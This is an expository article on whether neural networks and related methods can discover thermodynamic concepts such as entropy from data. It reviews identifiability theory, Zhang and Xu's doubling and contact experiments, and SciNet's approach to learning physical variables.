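# Machine discovery of physical concepts from data, and whether networks recover thermodynamics

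## What it means for a network to recover a physical concept

In machine discovery of physical concepts, researchers train a machine-learning system on observations of a physical system and then examine it for the quantities and laws that physicists use. In *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025) trained a neural network to pick the later of two pictures of simulated gas particles. The trained network computes one number for each picture, and that number behaves like the gas's entropy, although the researchers gave the network no knowledge of thermodynamics.

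Whether this amounts to discovering entropy depends on what one requires of a discovery, and researchers have required very different things.

### Training, representations and laws

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the function's outputs match known answers. Suppose a network takes two pictures and outputs p, the probability that the second came later. If the second did come later, a common measure of error, the cross-entropy, is −ln p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. A training program computes the average error over many examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

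A network with enough weights can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones, so researchers hold some data back. In *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019) trained their networks on 60% of their simulated data, used 20% to choose the design, and tested the final version on the last 20%.

A network turns its input into an output by computing intermediate numbers, layer by layer. Together these numbers are its representation of the input, and each one is a latent variable. Training scores the network only on its final output, so the intermediate numbers have no labels, and someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, they stand for. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call this work interpretation, which means translating what the machine learned into terms that people understand.

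A network can make accurate predictions without representing a physical concept or law. Suppose a network receives the energy and volume of a sealed gas and outputs its pressure. Each output is a prediction. Temperature is a concept, a variable that is not among the inputs and that makes the gas simpler to describe. PV = NkT is a law, which relates pressure, volume, particle number and temperature for every dilute gas. The network could predict pressure very well without either, by interpolating between the cases in its training data.

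The history of physics contains the same gaps. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which tests whether language models can find the laws of invented worlds, notes that people observed that mechanical systems conserve energy long before Noether's theorem explained why. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues describe how physics progressed from ancient pattern prediction to laws that summarise observations, such as Kepler's, and then to theories built on principles, such as relativity. They think AI's most visible contributions to physics have gone in the opposite direction, towards prediction.

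### The thermodynamics involved

Thermodynamics describes large systems, such as the air in a room, without following their particles. A system's microstate is the position and velocity of every particle. Its macrostate is the few bulk quantities, such as energy, volume and particle number, that describe it at equilibrium, once it has settled down. A great many microstates share one macrostate. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, illustrates this with five throws of a die. The ordered record 4, 2, 6, 2, 5 corresponds to a microstate, and its average, 3.8, to a macrostate. There are 7,776 possible records but only 26 possible averages, and the records are spread unevenly among them. The average is 3.8 for 735 records and 6 for only one, five sixes.

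Treating two identical tanks of gas as one system doubles the energy, volume and entropy. Physicists call these quantities extensive. Temperature and pressure stay the same, so they are called intensive.

Energy can enter a gas as work or as heat. Work is energy delivered by a moving part, such as a piston being pushed in. Heat is energy that flows between bodies in contact, from the one at higher temperature to the one at lower temperature. In a dilute gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy per particle. In an adiabatic process, no heat enters or leaves the system, though the surroundings may still do work on it.

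In *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, the mathematical physicists Lieb and Yngvason define adiabatic change using a weight, because they find the textbook notion of heat too vague to build on. State Y is accessible from state X if some device can turn X into Y and end up exactly as it began, with the only other change being that a weight has risen or fallen. The process may be as violent as one likes. For example, if a piston holding back a pound of hydrogen is released, the gas expands explosively and eventually settles into a new state. No adiabatic process can return it to its original state. A falling weight can press the gas back into its old volume, but the gas then has more energy than it did at the start.

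Entropy is a number that determines which changes are possible. Lieb and Yngvason prove that if accessibility obeys six axioms, and if any two states of a system are comparable (one is accessible from the other), then every state has an entropy S. Y is accessible from X exactly when S(X) is no larger than S(Y), and the entropies of separate systems add up. It follows that the entropy of a thermally insulated system never decreases, which is the second law of thermodynamics. Rudolf Clausius's older version of the law rules out any process whose only result is that heat passes from a body to a hotter one. In their original paper, *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason stress that a state of higher entropy is always accessible from a state of lower entropy in the same system, a half of the entropy principle that people often overlook.

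Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with particles through the formula S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates that share the macrostate and k is a constant. In the dice example, with k set to 1, the average 3.8 has an entropy of ln 735, or 6.6, and the average 6 has an entropy of zero. In information theory, the Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures uncertainty, and the cross-entropy used to train networks is a related quantity. Korbel shows that Boltzmann's and Shannon's entropies agree, apart from the factor k, for large numbers of independent particles. But cross-entropy during training measures the network's errors, so a fall in it gives no information about the entropy of any gas.

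Free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. For a system whose surroundings hold it at a fixed temperature, the change in F is the minimum work needed to take the system from one state to another. Compressing a mole of dilute gas to half its volume at 300 kelvin raises F by 1.7 kilojoules. If a fast compression takes 2.5 kilojoules of work, the extra 0.8 is dissipated work, which cannot be recovered. Dividing the dissipated work by the temperature gives the entropy production, the total entropy the process creates in the gas and its surroundings. For such systems, Seif and colleagues use the form of the second law in which the work, averaged over many runs, is at least the change in free energy. The averaging matters for very small systems, where a single run can by chance take less work than that.

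### Why particle data hide the second law

The equations that govern the particles work equally well with time reversed. If every velocity in a gas that has spread through its box were flipped, the particles would retrace their paths to the corner they came from. Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, explains the one-way behaviour of large systems by the relative numbers of microstates and by starting conditions, neither of which the equations contain. The number of microstates with all N particles in the left half of a box is about 2 to the power −N of the number in which the gas fills the box evenly. For ten particles that is one in 1,024, so a patient observer would see it happen. For a hundred it is about one in 10³⁰. A gas that starts in the left half therefore almost always spreads through the box, and the share of microstates that are exceptions shrinks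 exponentially as particles are added.

Entropy is also hard to find in particle data because Boltzmann's entropy depends on how many microstates share a macrostate, and a snapshot of the particles shows only one microstate. Someone, or something, also has to decide which microstates count as the same. Lebowitz points out that the entropy of J. Willard Gibbs, computed from the exact probabilities of the microstates, stays constant in an isolated system and grows only after the microstates are grouped. Scale matters too. *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior* (2007) quotes James Clerk Maxwell's observation that people know the second law from experience with bodies made of immense numbers of molecules. Lieb and Yngvason exclude single atoms from their theory because a state must still make sense when the system is scaled up or down, and a hydrogen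 atom can't be halved to give a smaller sample of hydrogen.

Kuroyanagi and Yuge note that most programs for finding laws look for them at the same scale as their data, deriving planetary laws from planetary positions, for example. Entropy is a harder test because it requires going from one scale to another.

### Four meanings of "recovered"

The weakest claim is that some number in the network correlates with the physical quantity. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small and often linear formula that they fit to the network's intermediate numbers to predict the quantity, and then check on fresh inputs. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which scientists speak of representation. It places this claim at the most permissive level, where a person's heart rate represents their excitement, or at the middle level if researchers also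 require that the information be easy to read out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, adds that a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Correlation is even weaker evidence of recovery in thermodynamics. When a gas is heated at fixed volume, its energy, temperature, pressure and entropy all rise together, so a latent variable that tracks one of them tracks all four. Distinguishing them requires data in which energy and volume vary separately.

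A stronger claim is that the network uses the number, and the evidence for that comes from intervening on the network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They removed from a network's representation the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, removed the same number of random directions as a control, and measured how the network's behaviour changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the requirement that a planted value should mislead the network in a predictable way. In the gas case, overwriting the number for an expanded gas with the number for a compressed one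 must flip the answer, because Kuroyanagi and Yuge designed the network so that its answer depends on each picture only through that number.

Showing that a network uses an internal number does not establish what the number represents. Baker and colleagues mention the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small moving dark spots and drives the frog to snap at prey. Biologists have known of its role for decades but still argue over exactly what it represents.

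The third meaning is equality up to harmless changes. Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers measure the same thing because their scales differ by an affine transformation, which multiplies by a constant and adds a constant. Changing the unit or zero of entropy is harmless in the same way, but cubing it is not. A latent variable equal to the cube of the entropy would put the states of a gas in the right order, which is enough to determine which state can lead to which, but it would not be additive. Two tanks with an entropy of 2 each have a total entropy of 4, whereas their cubes add up to 16 and the cube of the total is 64.

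To test for equality, researchers plot the latent variable against the known quantity and look for a straight line. Kuroyanagi and Yuge found a straight line for each number of particles they simulated, though its constants differed between particle numbers. This test requires already knowing the right answer. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying, where researchers check for a concept they already have in mind, from discovering, where they have none. Kuroyanagi and Yuge's gas study is a case of verifying. A separate mathematical question is whether the data could determine the quantity this closely. If so, theorists call the quantity identifiable.

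Transfer is the most demanding of the four. It requires the quantity to work on kinds of system that were not used in training, so held-back data from the same simulation do not test it. Lieb and Yngvason's entropy covers hydrogen, water and chemical reactions between them, but a number that equals the entropy of one gas may be only a formula for that gas. Kuroyanagi and Yuge trained their network on particles that only repel one another, and they list attracting particles, phase changes and systems out of equilibrium as future work.

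Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the weaker ones. Baker and colleagues warn that their levels do not nest, and a value in some layer could match the entropy perfectly even if nothing later in the network uses it. A study that shows a value equals the entropy therefore still has to show that the network uses it, unless the network's design guarantees this.

### Imposed, recovered and borrowed thermodynamics

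Many networks satisfy the laws of thermodynamics because their architecture guarantees it. *A Convex Route to Thermoelasticity* (Holthusen, Steinmann and Kuhl, 2026) uses such a network to model how materials stretch and conduct heat. One part of the network computes the internal energy from deformation and entropy. Another part computes a function whose slope gives the heat flow. The architecture forces this function to be convex, or bowl-shaped, with its lowest point where there is no temperature difference. Its slope always points uphill, away from the lowest point, which in the model's variables means from hot to cold, so the second law holds for any weights, even before training.

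The network contains a variable called entropy, which experiments do not measure. The model infers it from temperature, using the textbook relation that temperature is the rate at which energy grows with entropy. Holthusen and colleagues report accurate fits to measurements on soft tissue and filled rubber, which is evidence that the model is useful. But the fits do not show that the network discovered entropy from data, because the model included entropy and its defining relation from the start.

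There are good practical reasons for such designs. Benítez, López and Cazorla (2026), in *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery*, point out that a network trained to output both free energy and entropy may give values that contradict each other, because entropy must equal the rate at which free energy falls with temperature and ordinary training does not enforce this. A network may therefore give nearly correct values for both concepts without satisfying the law that relates them.

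Some studies instead use thermodynamic terms to describe training itself. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the error of a language model as a landscape of steep valleys with a gently sloping river along the bottom. Random variation in the training examples makes the weights jitter across the valley. The average extra error from this jitter is proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment of the weights, and does not depend on how steep the valley is. Similarly, the average energy of a particle on a spring depends on the temperature and not on the stiffness of the spring. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret the learning rate as a temperature. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model, with different final learning rates, the final error rose linearly with the learning rate, as predicted,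 except at the smallest values. However, the training data were web text and contained no physical system whose entropy the model might have found.

The studies that bear on discovery are those in which researchers withhold the thermodynamics and then look for it in the trained network. New ones keep appearing. *Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (2026) — 

an experiment with ten quantum bits in diamond — describes models that identify the direction of time from measured runs "without prior knowledge". Phrases of that kind usually mean that nobody wrote the physical law into the model. They leave room for built-in assumptions, the things researchers fix in the architecture, the data or the labels before training begins. In the gas study these include the thermal insulation of the container, the labels that mark which picture came later, and the decision to let the network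 keep one number per picture. Data can bring thermodynamics in unnoticed, too. Physicists often simulate magnets by Monte Carlo sampling, which draws microstates at random with probabilities that already depend on a chosen temperature, and a network that later finds temperature in those samples has found something the simulation put there.

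## Theory: what measurements can and cannot determine

A network can recover a quantity only if the data distinguish it from the alternatives. Suppose a box has two hidden properties, x and y, and two sensors, one reading x + y and the other x − y. When x is 3 and y is 2, the sensors read 5 and 1. An observer who sees only the readings could explain them with x and y, but could equally well suppose that the hidden properties are 5 and 1 and that each sensor reads one of them directly. The hidden properties could also be 2x + y and y, with different sensors to match. Any invertible remixing of x and y, meaning one from which x and y can be calculated, explains the readings equally well. More readings don't help, because the same remixing explains those too. Data like these, collected by watching a system without intervening in it, are called passive.

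### Independence is not enough

One way to narrow the choice is to assume that the hidden properties vary independently, so that a large x goes with a large y no more often than with a small one. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the remixing that makes the variables independent. SciNet, a network built to compress simulated physics experiments into a few numbers, relies on the same assumption. If the sensors are linear, so that each adds up fixed multiples of the hidden variables, ICA works as long as the variables do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two independent Gaussian variables with the same spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and the cloud looks the same after any rotation. This means x + y and x − y are independent too, so the data give no reason to prefer x and y.

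When sensors mix independent hidden variables nonlinearly, the measurements alone cannot determine those variables, whatever their distributions. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) cites a 1999 proof by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen that the nonlinear problem has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to one another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a sharper version. For two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. One such transformation stretches each variable until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the resulting round cloud of points, and then undoes the stretching.

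Suppose a program has found the true factors behind a collection of images. The transformed factors would generate the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images could determine which set of factors is the true one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning without labels needs an inductive bias, and that the bias has to suit the source of the data. They add that real sources may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect it to extend to others. Energy and temperature are not independent, so the theorem does not strictly apply to thermodynamics, but with linear sensors the simple algebra of the box causes the same problem.

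Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the time, training more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. Each network compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed it from them, while a penalty pushed the numbers towards independence. Whether the numbers matched the true factors seemed to depend more on the random starting point and the strength of the penalty than on the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without using the true factors, which a physicist studying an unfamiliar system would not know.

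### Information that narrows the choice

Theorists have since found several kinds of extra information that make hidden variables identifiable, including patterns over time. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews proofs that independent hidden variables become identifiable when each has its own pattern in time, such as a tendency to persist. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, generalised this to any additional fact that researchers can record with each observation. They train a program to tell true pairs of observation and fact from shuffled pairs, and prove that this recovers the hidden variables under suitable conditions. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists other routes to identifiability, including several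 views of the same object.

These methods can still recover less than thermodynamics needs. Nonlinear ICA determines the variables only up to their order, their sign and any rescaling that preserves the ranking of values, so a network could represent the cube of the entropy and still fit the data perfectly. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (2026) uses measurements taken at several temperatures, fields or other settings. The mechanism stays the same across these settings while the distribution of the hidden variables shifts. The paper's guarantee leaves open only the order of the variables and the zero and unit of each, which can be changed harmlessly. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cautions that such guarantees reduce flexibility and remain hard to extend to open-ended science.

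An experimenter can also change the system in a known way. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, proved that if one knows exactly how the hidden variables change, one can recover them up to the transformations that commute with the change, meaning those that give the same result whether applied before or after it. Suppose the experimenter doubles x and leaves y alone. Replacing y with 3y commutes with this, because either order gives 2x and 3y. Replacing x with x + y does not commute, because in the box, where x is 3 and y is 2, doubling x first gives 8 and replacing it first gives 10.

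### Doubling the system

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Blind Thermodynamic Ontology Discovery from Anonymous Experiments*, apply this idea to thermodynamics, with doubling as the first of four experiments. Their method uses linear algebra and curve fitting rather than a neural network. They describe a system at equilibrium by a few extensive quantities, which for a simple fluid are the energy U, the volume V and the particle number N. The entropy S is a function of these three. Each has an intensive partner, the rate at which S changes with it: 1/T for energy, P/T for volume and −μ/T for particle number, where μ, the chemical potential, measures how readily the system gives up particles. Each of six sensors reports a weighted sum of these six quantities, plus a constant offset and noise. The observer does not know the weights or the offsets.

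The box shows how doubling a system separates extensive from intensive quantities. Suppose x is extensive and starts at 3, and y is intensive and starts at 2. The sensors first read 5 and 1. Doubling the system raises x to 6 and leaves y at 2, so the sensors then read 8 and 4. Subtracting the first readings from the second cancels y and leaves (3, 3), which is x times its pattern on the two sensors, (1, 1). Subtracting the second readings from twice the first cancels x and leaves (2, −2), which is y times its pattern, (1, −1). The observer still does not know that x is 3, because the readings would be the same if x were 1.5 and the sensors were twice as sensitive to it.

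With three extensive quantities, the observer repeats this for many states. The differences fill a three-dimensional space of readings for the extensive quantities. The other combination, after subtracting its average, fills a second space for the intensive ones. Zhang and Xu prove that this split is unique if the states are varied enough. Within each space, any mixture of the three quantities still fits the readings.

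The example with one x and one y is arithmetic only, because no real system behaves that way. Since entropy doubles when U, V and N double, it must equal the sum of each extensive quantity times its partner:

S = U/T + PV/T − μN/T.

A small change in S therefore has one part from changes in U, V and N and another from changes in the partners. But the partners are by definition the rates at which S changes with U, V and N, so the first part is already the whole change, and the second must be zero:

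U d(1/T) + V d(P/T) − N d(μ/T) = 0.

This is the Gibbs–Duhem relation. For a system with a single extensive variable x, it reduces to x dy = 0, so its intensive partner y is constant and the observer could not tell it from the sensors' unknown offsets. Intensive quantities can vary only when there are at least two extensive variables. The intensive partners of two extensive variables are confined to a curve, and those of three to a surface.

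The curve matters in practice because a short piece of it looks straight. If an observer samples only nearby states, the intensive quantities seem to vary in one fewer direction than they should, and the observer has to detect the missing direction from the curve's bend. Zhang and Xu prove that when the range of states shrinks tenfold, the signal shrinks tenfold in the ordinary directions and a hundredfold in the missing one. In their simulations with 0.1% noise, a narrow range gave success rates of 72% for a fluid and 65% for a magnet, while a broad range gave 100% for both.

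The size of the copy also matters, because enlarging a system by only a tenth makes the noise in the extensive differences ten times as large as doubling does. An exact enlargement leaves temperature and pressure unchanged, so it cannot push the system into a different phase, although Zhang and Xu chose doubling because they feared a larger factor could.

### Contact, loops and reservoirs

The second experiment pairs each extensive quantity with its intensive partner. Two systems touch through a wall that lets one quantity pass. If the wall lets energy pass, energy flows until 1/T is the same on both sides. Zhang and Xu assume only a gauge at each wall that works like a thermometer without numbers. A higher reading means a higher value, but equal steps on the gauge need not mean equal steps in the value.

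Calibrating the gauges relies on a symmetry that every smooth entropy function has. The rate at which 1/T changes with volume equals the rate at which P/T changes with energy, because both are the same second derivative of S. Suppose each scale is stretched by its own function. The local stretch of the 1/T scale multiplies the first rate, and the local stretch of the P/T scale multiplies the second, so the rates stay equal only if the stretches are equal. Since one stretch depends only on 1/T and the other only on P/T, both must be the same constant if 1/T and P/T can vary separately. This leaves one unknown scale factor shared by all the gauges and a separate unknown offset for each.

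This argument fails if the rates are zero. In a dilute gas with a fixed number of particles, 1/T does not depend on volume and P/T does not depend on energy, so stretching the scales causes no detectable inconsistency. A wall that lets particles through restores the link, because both quantities change with N. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that gauges not connected by such a chain of responses keep separate scale factors. The argument also needs at least three extensive variables. With only two, the Gibbs–Duhem relation prevents their conjugate variables from varying independently.

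Once the pairs are matched, the observer can compute a change in entropy by multiplying each small change in an extensive quantity by its partner and adding the results. The third experiment takes the system slowly around a closed loop of states. If entropy is a property of the state, the total must be zero. The symmetry guarantees a zero total for small loops, but not for loops around a hole in the range of states. Zhang and Xu construct a ring-shaped range in which every local check passes, yet each circuit adds 1.26 to the total. The loop experiment rules out such false entropies.

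The entropy must also be concave, which means that two systems that pool their energy, volume and particles never end up with less entropy than they had apart. Zhang and Xu test this by going around a cycle of observed states, multiplying each change in energy, volume or particles by its partner (1/T for energy) at the state where the step starts, and adding up the results. If the entropy is concave, the sum is never negative. Suppose a gas of fixed volume has a 1/T of 0.5 when its energy is 1 and of 0.25 when its energy is 4. The cycle between these two states gives 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. If 1/T rose from 0.25 to 0.5 instead, the sum would be −0.75. That gas would get colder as it gained energy, and the temperatures of two samples in contact would move further apart, because the colder one would keep drawing energy from the hotter. A standard shortest-path algorithm can check every cycle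 without listing them.

The same sum can be used to detect boiling. Coexisting liquid and vapour have equal temperature, pressure and chemical potential, so the sum for the pair is zero. Zhang and Xu's example is a fluid that obeys the van der Waals equation, a simple formula for gases and liquids. In the equation's own units, at a temperature of 0.85, the liquid has a volume of 0.51 per particle, the vapour has a volume of 2.65 per particle, and both have a pressure of 0.22. The equation also allows states between these two in which the pressure rises as the fluid expands. These states are unstable, and cycles through them give negative sums.

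The fourth experiment connects the system to reservoirs, surroundings so large that they hold an intensive quantity constant. The observer learns which combinations of reservoirs leave the system with one definite equilibrium. A fluid in contact with reservoirs for temperature, pressure and chemical potential together has no definite size, because nothing fixes the amount of fluid. A kettle of boiling water at fixed temperature and pressure has a definite amount of water but no definite share of steam. Zhang and Xu prove that, for a stable system, the combinations that give one definite equilibrium form a mathematical structure called a matroid and do not depend on how the observer expresses the hidden quantities. At a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization, some of these combinations no longer give one definite equilibrium.

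### The freedom that remains

Zhang and Xu prove that these experiments leave the observer three choices. First, the observer may use any independent combinations of the extensive quantities, such as U + 2V in place of U, as long as the partners change to match. With U + 2V and V as the extensive pair, the partners become 1/T and P/T − 2/T, and every change in entropy stays the same. Second, the observer may multiply all the partners by one positive constant, which amounts to changing the unit of temperature. Third, the observer may add a separate constant to each partner, which adds fixed multiples of U, V and N to the entropy. Only these choices remain after the contact step, and the loop and reservoir experiments do not reduce them. Those experiments are used to reject false candidates and describe the stable ones.

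Zhang and Xu describe the added constants as a choice of baseline for entropy, which is accurate for particle number. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, written for users of a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the entropy at a single state is arbitrary and only differences between states matter. A constant added to 1/T changes more than the baseline. Adding 0.001 per kelvin turns temperatures of 300 and 600 kelvin into 231 and 375, and their ratio, which limits how much work an engine can extract from heat, falls from 2 to about 1.6. It also adds a multiple of energy to the entropy, so the altered entropy can decrease in processes where the real one cannot. When a gas expands slowly in an insulated cylinder, its entropy stays constant and its energy falls, so entropy plus any positive multiple of energy also falls.

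The rival quantity therefore passes all four of Zhang and Xu's experiments but violates the second law. To exclude it, an observer needs an experiment that detects work, such as the rising or falling weight that Lieb and Yngvason use to define adiabatic change. Their axioms fix entropy up to its unit and zero. Zhang and Xu's procedure leaves more freedom, because it identifies only the family of quantities to which temperature and entropy belong.

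### Tests on simulated systems

Zhang and Xu tested the procedure on the van der Waals fluid and on the Curie–Weiss magnet, a textbook model in which every spin responds to the average of all the others. They computed the true quantities from formulas that the procedure never received, and mixed them using 100 random sets of sensor weights. Each mixture was ten times more sensitive to some combinations of the hidden quantities than to others, and the noise was 0.3%. The procedure counted as successful only if it passed every step.

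The published success rates for ordinary stable states are inconsistent. The text gives 97% for the fluid and 99% for the magnet, but the table it refers to gives 100% for both. A second table, which compares methods, gives 97% and 100%. A separate test of the doubling step alone gives 94%, with the same noise and sensitivity ratio but 50 mixtures. Differences this large could arise by chance between separate runs of 50 or 100 trials, but the text and the first table describe the same test, so their figures should match. The procedure works most of the time under these conditions, but the exact rate is uncertain by a few percentage points.

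The procedure succeeded less often on harder states of the fluid. At the edge of stability, where some responses vanish, it succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 99% for the magnet at its critical point. It rejected every unstable state. Success stayed at 97% or more up to 0.3% noise. At 1% noise, 91 of 92 failures began in the doubling step. Poorly conditioned sensors also made that step less reliable. When the sensors were a hundred times more sensitive to some combinations than to others, the procedure succeeded in 76% of trials.

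Two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and FastICA, a common program for ICA, never succeeded, even when Zhang and Xu chose the best possible division of each method's six outputs into two groups of three. PCA looks for perpendicular directions along which the readings vary most, but random sensor weights do not keep the hidden quantities perpendicular. FastICA looks for independent variables, but intensive quantities depend on extensive ones. The spaces they found were 45 to 69 degrees away from the true ones, while the doubling step was off by about one degree at most. But neither method can use the knowledge that two readings come from a system and its double, so the comparison shows the value of the experiment more than that of the algebra.

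A neural network trained on the same problem predicted with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect, but Zhang and Xu report that it did not separate the extensive from the intensive quantities. A network trained only to predict has no output that could show the separation, so this result is weak evidence about its latent variables.

Zhang and Xu also removed the experiments one at a time. Without doubling, a wrong split of the readings, 78 degrees from the true one, reproduced the data to within rounding error, so a learner who assumed no physics could not tell which split was correct. An observer who assumed that extensive quantities scale with size might do better with passive data from systems of many sizes, because enlarging a system moves its readings along a straight line. Zhang and Xu did not test this case. They examined one published record, of how much water dissolves in an alcohol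 at 21 points, and found no doubled samples or contact experiments in it.

### Are the fluid data measurements?

The last test used reference data for six real substances (water, carbon dioxide, methane, nitrogen, ammonia and propane) from NIST's online Chemistry WebBook. For each substance, Zhang and Xu took pairs of liquid and vapour that coexist at the same temperature, and made false pairs whose temperatures did not match. They kept the algorithm's settings from the simulated systems. It accepted 94.5% of the true coexistence lines (567 of 600) and rejected 98.5% of the mismatched ones (591 of 600). Water and ammonia had the lowest acceptance, 88% each, and nitrogen the lowest rejection, 92%. The 600 trials of each kind are not independent, because they come from only 30 stretches of data, five per substance, each run through 20 simulated sets of sensors.

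According to IAPWS, the international association that sets reference values for water and steam, NIST computes the WebBook values for water from the association's 1995 formulation, so they are not raw measurements. The formulation is one equation for the free energy as a function of density and temperature, and every other property follows from it by differentiation (IAPWS, 2018). The part that describes how real water departs from an ideal gas has 56 terms. Lemmon's tables for carbon dioxide, methane, nitrogen and propane in *Thermophysical Properties of Fluids*, and for ammonia in *Thermophysical Properties of Selected Fluids at Saturation* (2010), also come from equations of state. Both works refer readers to the WebBook for further calculations, which strongly suggests that its values for these substances come from equations of state too.

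Quantities derived from a single free-energy function automatically obey the symmetry between second derivatives. IAPWS also finds the coexisting states of water by solving the equations for phase equilibrium, so liquid and vapour have matching pressure and chemical potential by construction. The IAPWS formula therefore guarantees the Clapeyron equation, which relates the slope of the boiling curve to the heat and the change in volume during boiling. Zhang and Xu report that the tables satisfied this equation to within 0.23%. They present this as an independent check, but for water it is not independent. The small discrepancies probably come from rounding and from estimating slopes between rows.

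The test still has some value. The equations fit large bodies of measurements, and for water the fit lies within the experimental uncertainty almost everywhere, so the algorithm worked on surfaces much closer to those of real substances than the van der Waals formula provides. But the tables list values per mole, so Zhang and Xu had to compute the doubling of a propane sample rather than measure it, and they also simulated the sensors and their noise. Measurements on a real fluid would add leaks, drifting instruments and samples that had not fully settled. The water formula is also weakest close to the critical point, where IAPWS warns of unphysical behaviour in quantities that depend on second derivatives, and the reservoir experiment relies on such quantities.

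### What the theorems assume

*Position* (2026) argues that flexible prediction alone does not guarantee the discovery of a mechanism, but that discovery can become possible when researchers state how their measurements relate to what they want to find. Zhang and Xu do state this. They assume linear sensors, which add up fixed multiples of the hidden quantities. Doubling the system cannot by itself distinguish energy from entropy, or from energy multiplied by some function of temperature, since all of these double. Only the assumption of linear sensors excludes such products.

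Common instruments break the rule. A pressure gauge measures P, which is the ratio of P/T to 1/T, not a weighted sum of them. With such instruments, the extensive half of the doubling step would still work, because anything that doubling leaves unchanged cancels in the difference, but the intensive half would contain the wrong quantities. The contact experiment allows nonlinear gauges but assumes idealised walls. A wall that passes only energy is easy to build, but one that passes only volume is not, because a moving wall does work, which transfers energy too.

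The rule that doubling a system doubles its energy is also an approximation. Two equal drops of water that merge have twice the volume of one drop but less than twice the surface, and so less than twice the surface energy. Gravity makes the energy of a star grow faster than its mass. The energy of the Curie–Weiss magnet doubles only because physicists weaken the force between each pair of spins as they add more spins. With a fixed force, the energy would roughly quadruple.

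The theorems also assume that the observer has exactly twice as many sensors as extensive quantities and knows how many variables there are, but this number is not given in advance. *On the foundations of thermodynamics* (2007) describes a gas that contains two kinds of particle that no available experiment can tell apart, in proportions that vary from sample to sample. A model with two extensive variables, the volume and a total amount, and a model with three both agree with every measurement, although they can assign different values to the chemical potential. Better data can overturn the simpler model, as when thermodynamic measurements forced chemists to treat hydrogen as a mixture of two forms instead of a single substance.

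## Simulated experiments in mechanics and quantum physics

Zhang and Xu's observer knows in advance which experiments to carry out. In an older line of research, a neural network is trained on simulated measurements and learns which variables to use. This research began with SciNet, which researchers at ETH Zurich first presented in 2018. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, modelled SciNet on the way a physicist handles an experiment. A physicist who watches a ball move at constant speed notes its starting position and speed, then answers questions about the ball from those two numbers alone.

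### A few independent numbers

SciNet consists of two networks. The encoder turns an observation, such as fifty positions of a pendulum, into a few numbers, called the representation. The decoder takes the representation and a question, such as a time, and outputs an answer, such as the pendulum's position at that time. Each training example contains an observation, a question and the correct answer. The decoder gets information about the observation only through the representation. Ordinary networks lack this constraint and can encode information they barely use. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network from which a probe could read a pendulum's energy almost perfectly, but overwriting that energy barely changed the network's next prediction.

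Iten and colleagues require the representation to hold only as many numbers as it needs to answer all the questions, and they require those numbers to be statistically independent across the training data. They stress that these requirements are a choice about what makes a good description and do not follow from the physical system.

A single real number can store several quantities because it has room for endlessly many digits. It could hold a position of 3.5 and a speed of 2.7, for example, by alternating their digits, as 32.57. Counting the numbers in a representation is therefore meaningful only if such encodings are ruled out. Iten and colleagues do this by requiring a smooth decoder, in which a small change in the representation makes a small change in the answer. They prove that if the questions can tell apart n independent ways in which the observations vary, the representation needs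 at least n numbers, because a smooth map cannot spread a line over a whole surface, or a surface through a solid. They also prove that n numbers are enough for a network that has to reproduce its entire input. In the main text, they state that the minimum is exactly n for questions in general, but their proof for that case shows only that at least n are needed.

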